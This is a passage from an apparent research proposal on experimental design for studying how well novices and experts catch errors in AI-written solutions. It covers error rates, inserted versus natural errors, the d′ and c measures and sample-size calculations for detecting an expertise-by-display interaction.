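Half of the answers in the main experiment should be wrong, although a useful AI would make far fewer mistakes. Suppose a checker judges 40 answers, rejecting 70% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones, so that her d′ is 1.20. If 20 answers are wrong, the estimate of her d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.42. If only four are wrong, the standard error rises to about 0.70, because four answers are too few to estimate how often she catches errors. At that error rate, she would have to judge about 108 answers to bring it back to 0.42. This would take nearly two hours instead of 40 minutes at a minute per answer, which is about the pace of Zhou and colleagues' students. Their study used nine wrong answers for every right one, a ratio that would instead make it hard to estimate how often she rejects right answers.

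Using so many errors has a drawback, because people judge differently when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them.

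Checkers who expect half of an AI's answers to be wrong may be more suspicious than they would be at work, and so harder to persuade. The main experiment would therefore measure d′ (how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) better than it would predict how many errors they would miss at work. Another group could judge 200 answers over several days, 20 of them wrong, to test whether the results hold when errors are rare.

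In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% but varied the share among the items that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback items were cancerous. All groups in the verification experiment should therefore practise on the same mix of right and wrong answers, preferably the mix they will later judge.

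### Inserted errors and natural ones

Researchers can insert errors into correct solutions or collect mistakes an AI has made on its own. Zhou and colleagues inserted errors to compare nine types of error systematically. Inserting errors also lets researchers put the same number in familiar and unfamiliar steps and know exactly which line is wrong.

But an inserted error can be unnaturally easy to find. If someone changes 495 to 4,950 and leaves the next line as 90 + 495 = 585, the two lines contradict each other, so the researchers should recalculate everything that follows the error. Even then, an inserted error may lack the plausible reason that an AI might give for its own mistake. Inserted errors could therefore lead the researchers to overestimate how well people check answers and underestimate how much an AI's explanations persuade them.

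An AI will probably make natural errors more often in difficult steps, so familiar steps would supply few examples, and those few might be unusual. People may also disagree about which line went wrong. The main experiment should use inserted errors because it has to control where errors occur. A smaller set of natural errors, located by independent experts, would show whether the result applies to the mistakes people meet in practice. If experts did worse with full reasoning only on inserted errors, an employer would have little reason to shorten the reasoning.

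### What to measure

The main outcome should be d′, with c reported beside it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar distinction between the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell situations apart. Accuracy alone could reverse with expertise just because the reasoning persuaded everyone equally, as in the earlier example of the novice and the expert.

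Some people will catch all 20 errors, which makes z infinite. A common remedy, which *Represented but misread* (2026) uses for judgments by language models, is the log-linear correction. It adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of answers:

corrected hit rate = (errors caught + 0.5) / (wrong answers + 1)

A perfect score then becomes 20.5/21, or 97.6%. The false-alarm rate gets the same correction.

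In the groups that see some reasoning, participants who reject an answer should also name the faulty step or say that it must be hidden. The computer would record how long each verdict took, and participants would rate their effort after every ten answers.

A week later, everyone would solve new problems without help, to measure the outcome that the teaching research is about. If experts who saw full reasoning learned less from it but judged answers just as well, the reversal would hold for learning and not for verification. If the learning scores showed no reversal either, we could conclude little from the experiment about whether the effect transfers, because it would not have produced the effect.

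But half of the solutions contain errors, which could change what people learn from them. An extra group should study only correct solutions, in brief or full form, as an ordinary lesson.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares experts who see full reasoning with experts who see the brief version. As before, a higher c means an expert is more ready to accept answers.

| If this is true | d′ | c | Errors they miss | Time and effort | Later unaided test |
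|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps overload them | Lower | No particular change | Mainly those that require comparing distant lines | Both higher | Lower |
| The reasoning persuades them | About the same | Higher | More of most kinds | Little change | No clear prediction |
| They skip familiar steps | About the same | About the same | Those in steps they can do themselves, with either display | Slightly higher | About the same |
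| The reversal does not transfer | The same or higher | About the same | No more than before, and perhaps fewer | More time | Lower |

Experts should learn less from full reasoning whether it overloads them or the reversal fails to transfer to verification, so only the verdicts can distinguish these two explanations. The novices' verdicts would help to identify persuasion, which should raise c among novices as well as experts.

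In Benk and Miller's experiment, the AI recommendations that shifted c had no significant overall effect on d′, which resembles the persuasion pattern. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but about the same c. But all the participants were laypeople, and c in this experiment did not measure how ready they were to accept the AI's answer.

Skipping is harder to detect, since an expert should easily spot an error in a familiar step. After the main session, the researchers could show her each faulty line by itself. If she rejects 95% of them in isolation but caught only 70% in the full solutions, she either skipped those lines or lost track of them. An eye tracker would help distinguish the two. More than one explanation could be true, and the results would then mix the patterns in the table.

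### How many people?

In the simplest version, experts and novices each see either brief or full reasoning, which gives four groups, and each person has one score. The interaction, δ, is the effect of full reasoning on novices minus its effect on experts, in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 31.4 / δ²

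The 4 is there because δ combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For learning, the meta-analysis that Learning & the Brain describes gives a δ of 0.505 + 0.428 = 0.933.

| Possible result for verification | δ | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full reversal as large as the one for learning | 0.933 | 36 | 144 |
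| The same benefit for novices and no effect on experts | 0.505 | 123 | 492 |
| An interaction a third as large as the one for learning | 0.311 | 324 | about 1,300 |

The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. An experiment of that size, split into four equal groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 0.64 or larger. An experiment with 144 people would have only a 15% chance of detecting the smallest interaction in the table. Such a low chance would not be unusual in psychology. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies and estimated that their median chance of detecting a typical interaction was 18%.

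A small experiment can also mislead when its result is significant. If the true interaction were 0.311, an experiment with 144 people would reach significance only when it overestimated the effect, and its significant results would average about 0.83. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) gives a similar example in which significant results exaggerate the true effect more than threefold.

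Even a study of 144 people would not justify hiding reasoning from experts, because an interaction can be significant when novices gain a lot and the effect on experts remains uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting harm of 0.428 among experts, the researchers would need 86 experts per display, or 172 in all. With 36 experts per display, the chance is about 44%.

### More answers per person

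Having each person judge more answers reduces the number of people needed. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, give the formula:

σₛ = √(σ_b² + σ_w²/k)

Here σₛ is the spread of people's measured scores, σ_b is the spread of their true scores, σ_w is the variation between one person's responses, and k is the number of responses per person. For example, suppose checkers average 80% accuracy, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single verdict is either right or wrong, so it has a standard deviation of about 40 points. If full reasoning raises novices' accuracy by 5 points and lowers experts' by 5, detecting the interaction takes about 132 people per group if each person checks five answers, 57 if each checks 20, and 44 if each checks 40. Increasing this to 80 answers saves only six more people per group, and no number of answers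 would bring the figure below 31, because people's true accuracies differ. The calculation is simplest for accuracy, but d′ also becomes more precise with more answers.

Participants can also improve during a long session. Benk and Miller's participants judged ten items with feedback and then ten without, and their d′ was higher in the second set. After 80 medical-test problems, some people who started as novices might no longer be novices. The experiment should therefore give no feedback after the practice items, mix the problem types evenly through the session, and compare early verdicts with late ones.

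Each person could also judge some answers with brief reasoning and others with full reasoning. In simulations, *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found that mixed designs of this kind raised the chance of detecting an interaction by 75%. But it would then be hard to tell which display a person had learned from, so this design suits a separate experiment without the later test.

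### Finding the experts

Novices are easy to recruit online, but extra novices can't make up for a shortage of experts. Detecting an interaction of 0.311 would require at least 162 experts per display, even with unlimited novices. A hospital with six pathologists could not supply enough people for any version of this design. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used laypeople or crowd workers. Some professions may be easier to recruit from. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), for example, reports on an experiment with teachers about why experts miss an AI's errors.

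The researchers could instead create experts, as Rey and Fischer did for statistics. They would randomly assign people to several hours of practice on medical-test problems or on something unrelated, then use the pretest to confirm that the practice had worked. These experts would have only a narrow skill, so a smaller group of professionals should judge the same answers. If 20 statisticians judged 100 answers each, the researchers could estimate each statistician's d′ fairly well but detect only a large difference between the displays.
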